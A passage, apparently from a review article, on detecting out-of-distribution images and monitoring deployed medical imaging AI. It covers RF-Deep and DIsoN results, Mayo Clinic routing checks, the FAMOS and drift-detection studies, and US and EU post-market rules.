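The forest is trained on labelled examples, and 20 familiar and 20 foreign scans were enough. A hospital doesn't know what kind of foreign scan will arrive next, so Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan recommend averaging several forests, each trained on a different kind. The table gives FPR@95 for the averaged version. None of its forests was trained on the kinds of scan in the last two rows.

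| Foreign scans | Softmax | Mahalanobis | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 38.4% | 45.1% | 19.9% |
| Chest scans, no COVID-19 | 49.3% | 58.5% | 32.7% |
| Kidney cancer | 23.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Healthy abdomen | 34.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Chest scans, COVID-19 | 36.3% | 95.9% | 25.9% |
| Breast cancer | 34.6% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

RF-Deep had an advantage in this comparison because the other two detectors used no foreign scans. But a forest trained on the same scans with conventional measurements of the outlined region, such as texture, did worse on the blood clots, so RF-Deep's features matter too. The familiar and foreign scans also came from different collections, so the forests could have merely learned to recognise particular collections. RF-Deep's results on the last two rows make this less likely.

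RF-Deep is least reliable when the false outline is small. Among near-OOD scans with a predicted tumour volume below 4.3 cubic centimetres, the averaged forests missed 69% of the scans with blood clots and 54% of the COVID-negative scans. A forest trained on the matching type of OOD scan missed 6% and 17%, respectively. These misses are worrying because small false outlines are probably the hardest for a busy reader to dismiss.

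### Comparing an image with training data elsewhere

A hospital usually has the trained model but not the patient images used to train it, which the developer may be unable to share. Most detectors therefore keep only a summary of the training data, such as class means. *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compares a new image with the original training images without transferring either.

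The method trains a small classifier to tell one new image from all the training images. If the new image resembles them, this takes many rounds of training. If it has something they lack, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion, the classifier can separate it quickly. A small number of rounds therefore means that the image is foreign. Each round has three steps:

1. The developer trains a copy of the classifier on its own images, all labelled 0.
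2. The hospital trains another copy on the new image alone, labelled 1.
3. The hospital sends its network weights θ_H to the developer, which combines them with its own weights, θ_D, and returns the result.

θ = 0.8 · θ_D + 0.2 · θ_H

Training stops when the combined classifier has recognised the new image in five checks in a row and labels at least 85% of the training images correctly. If each side takes a single gradient step per round, the result is exactly the same as training in one place on batches with four training images for every copy of the new one. In practice, both sides take many steps per round to reduce communication, so the match is approximate.

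A network can memorise one image quickly, which would make every image look foreign. Wagner and colleagues prevent this by randomly cropping and flipping the image during training, which raised AUROC by 14 points on the skin photographs. They also compare the new image only with training images of its predicted class. The table gives FPR@95 for this version. CIDER trains the classifier to form compact, well-separated classes.

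| Foreign feature | Mahalanobis | CIDER | DIsoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker in a chest X-ray | 90.0% | 68.5% | 60.5% |
| Ruler in a skin photograph | 60.6% | 60.6% | 40.1% |
| Text on a breast ultrasound | 73.2% | 85.7% | 67.9% |

DIsoN does best on all three tests but still accepts 40% to 68% of the out-of-distribution (OOD) images. On *OpenMIBOOD*'s tissue slides, it accepts 81% of near-OOD images and 5% of far-OOD ones. The OOD images in the skin test contain a ruler, which doesn't change the diagnosis, so the test doesn't measure detection of unseen diseases. Such an image needs an alarm only if the ruler affects the classifier's answer.

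Each image takes between 40 seconds and four minutes to process. At four minutes per image, a service that handled 10,000 images a week would need four graphics processors running day and night, and the developer's server would always have to be available. Exchanging weights instead of images doesn't guarantee privacy, because weights trained on a single image can reveal something about it.

### Monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

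All the results above come from stored images. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe the monitoring of systems in use. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department runs 17 algorithms of its own, mostly for CT and MRI, which together process more than 10,000 series of images a week.

Its input checks use information about the scan, not an OOD score computed from the image. Routing rules use the labels attached to each series to determine which algorithm, if any, should receive it. Staff review measurements such as scanner settings and patient age every week, and an alert goes out when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside its previous range. They also use control charts, a manufacturing technique that sets a normal range from past values. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes these charts as one way to monitor medical AI.

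An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck, trained only on images from conventional CT scanners, began to fail on many images from new "photon-counting" scanners. Individual error reports showed no clear pattern, but an annual review found that the failures came from very large images and very thin slices. The team changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres, and began developing a new model.

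When the algorithm produced an outline, specialists finished the case in a median of 19 minutes, compared with 44 minutes when it failed. The algorithm had often run for more than an hour on the large images before failing, so excluding them also avoided long waits. These failures were easy to notice because the algorithm gave no output. The clinic relies on people to find outlines that are plausible but wrong. Specialists correct the outlines from some algorithms, and radiologists can accept, reject or send back the results of others.

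The rules can also reject familiar images. One algorithm's weekly number of runs dropped to zero because someone had changed the text description of the MRI series it needed. The images were still suitable, but they no longer matched the rule. Tracking the number of runs revealed the problem, which an OOD detector would have missed because it would never have received the images.

Cook and colleagues don't report the number of alerts per week, the false-alarm rate, the time staff spend on alerts, or whether monitoring reduced diagnostic errors. The difference between 19 and 44 minutes measures the value of having an outline rather than the monitor's value.

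### Simulated monitoring

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed their monitoring system at two National Health Service trusts in the UK, but ran it on past chest X-rays rather than those of current patients. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

FAMOS converts each X-ray into features with a pretrained network and computes its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average X-ray. It flagged a small proportion of images, mostly because of quality problems that staff could correct. But the threshold is just above the 90th percentile of the distances, so a hospital that takes 500 similar X-rays a day could have up to 50 alarms a day, even if nothing is wrong with the images.

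The study has input results from only one of the trusts, because the platform deleted the other's raw monitoring data after 30 days. FAMOS also tracked how often readers accepted the AI's findings. Over three months, agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as possible automation bias, a tendency to trust the machine too much. The evidence is thin, with four readers per trust. But if the effect is real, deferring a doubtful image to a clinician offers less protection when the clinician can see the AI's answer.

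Detecting a change in the mix of patients requires testing images in batches, because each image may look normal on its own. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated such changes with 130,486 retinal images from people screened for diabetic eye disease. Their classifier detected between 50% and 79% of the cases needing referral, depending on the patient's ethnic group. The 50% figure comes from only 261 test images, but the detection rate was also low, at 54%, for white patients, who had 2,977 images. A clinic with a different mix of patients could therefore miss many more cases than the original validation suggested.

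The most successful test trained a network to tell newer images apart from those in the original data. If the network does better than chance on images it hasn't seen, the two sets must differ. With 500 training and 500 test images from each set, the test reliably detected a shift towards lower image quality or more patients with other eye diseases. It needed only 100 training and 50 test images from each set to detect images of lower quality than any in the original data. A shift to patients of one sex was much harder to detect, and even with 30,000 training images, the test detected it only 79% of the time.

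Most of these simulated changes were extreme because the new data came entirely from one group. When Koch and colleagues only made low-quality images more common, the tests detected the change less often. In 2024, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examined a natural change, the appearance of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It found that monitoring a model's accuracy alone was a poor way to detect changes in the data, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images.

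Monitoring matters more when no radiologist checks the result. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses systems in the UK that would report normal X-rays on their own. Hospitals usually find errors by comparing one radiologist's report with another's, and such a system would remove that check. The paper suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI classifies as normal. These checks would also catch errors on images that no OOD detector flags.

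None of these studies provides prospective evidence that an OOD detector prevents diagnostic errors. Such evidence would come from a trial in which one group of clinicians received the alarms during ordinary work and a comparison group didn't. The trial would also have to measure the number of false alarms and the time spent on them, since a detector that catches a few dangerous images could still do harm by delaying the reading of many ordinary ones.

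### What the US and the EU require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after they go on sale. Koch and colleagues write that AI systems count as medical devices if their makers intend them for patient care, and that manufacturers must monitor them to show that they still perform as validated. They also point to the FDA's "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes planned changes to an AI device.

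*The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* reported in 2024 that approvals in the US and Europe relied mostly on retrospective data. Surveillance after approval concentrated on malfunctions, serious injuries and deaths rather than continuing accuracy, so it could miss an algorithm that slowly becomes less accurate on a new scanner. The EU's Medical Device Regulation does require clinical follow-up, but its depth may vary with the device's purpose and risks.

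The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring after sale. According to *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, published in October 2026, neither the Act nor the medical-device rules seem to specify measures of drift suited to models that produce free text. The paper recommends that each hospital keep a fixed set of reference cases and regularly run the model on them. This would reveal an unannounced change to the model but not a change in the patients or scanners, because the reference cases stay the same.
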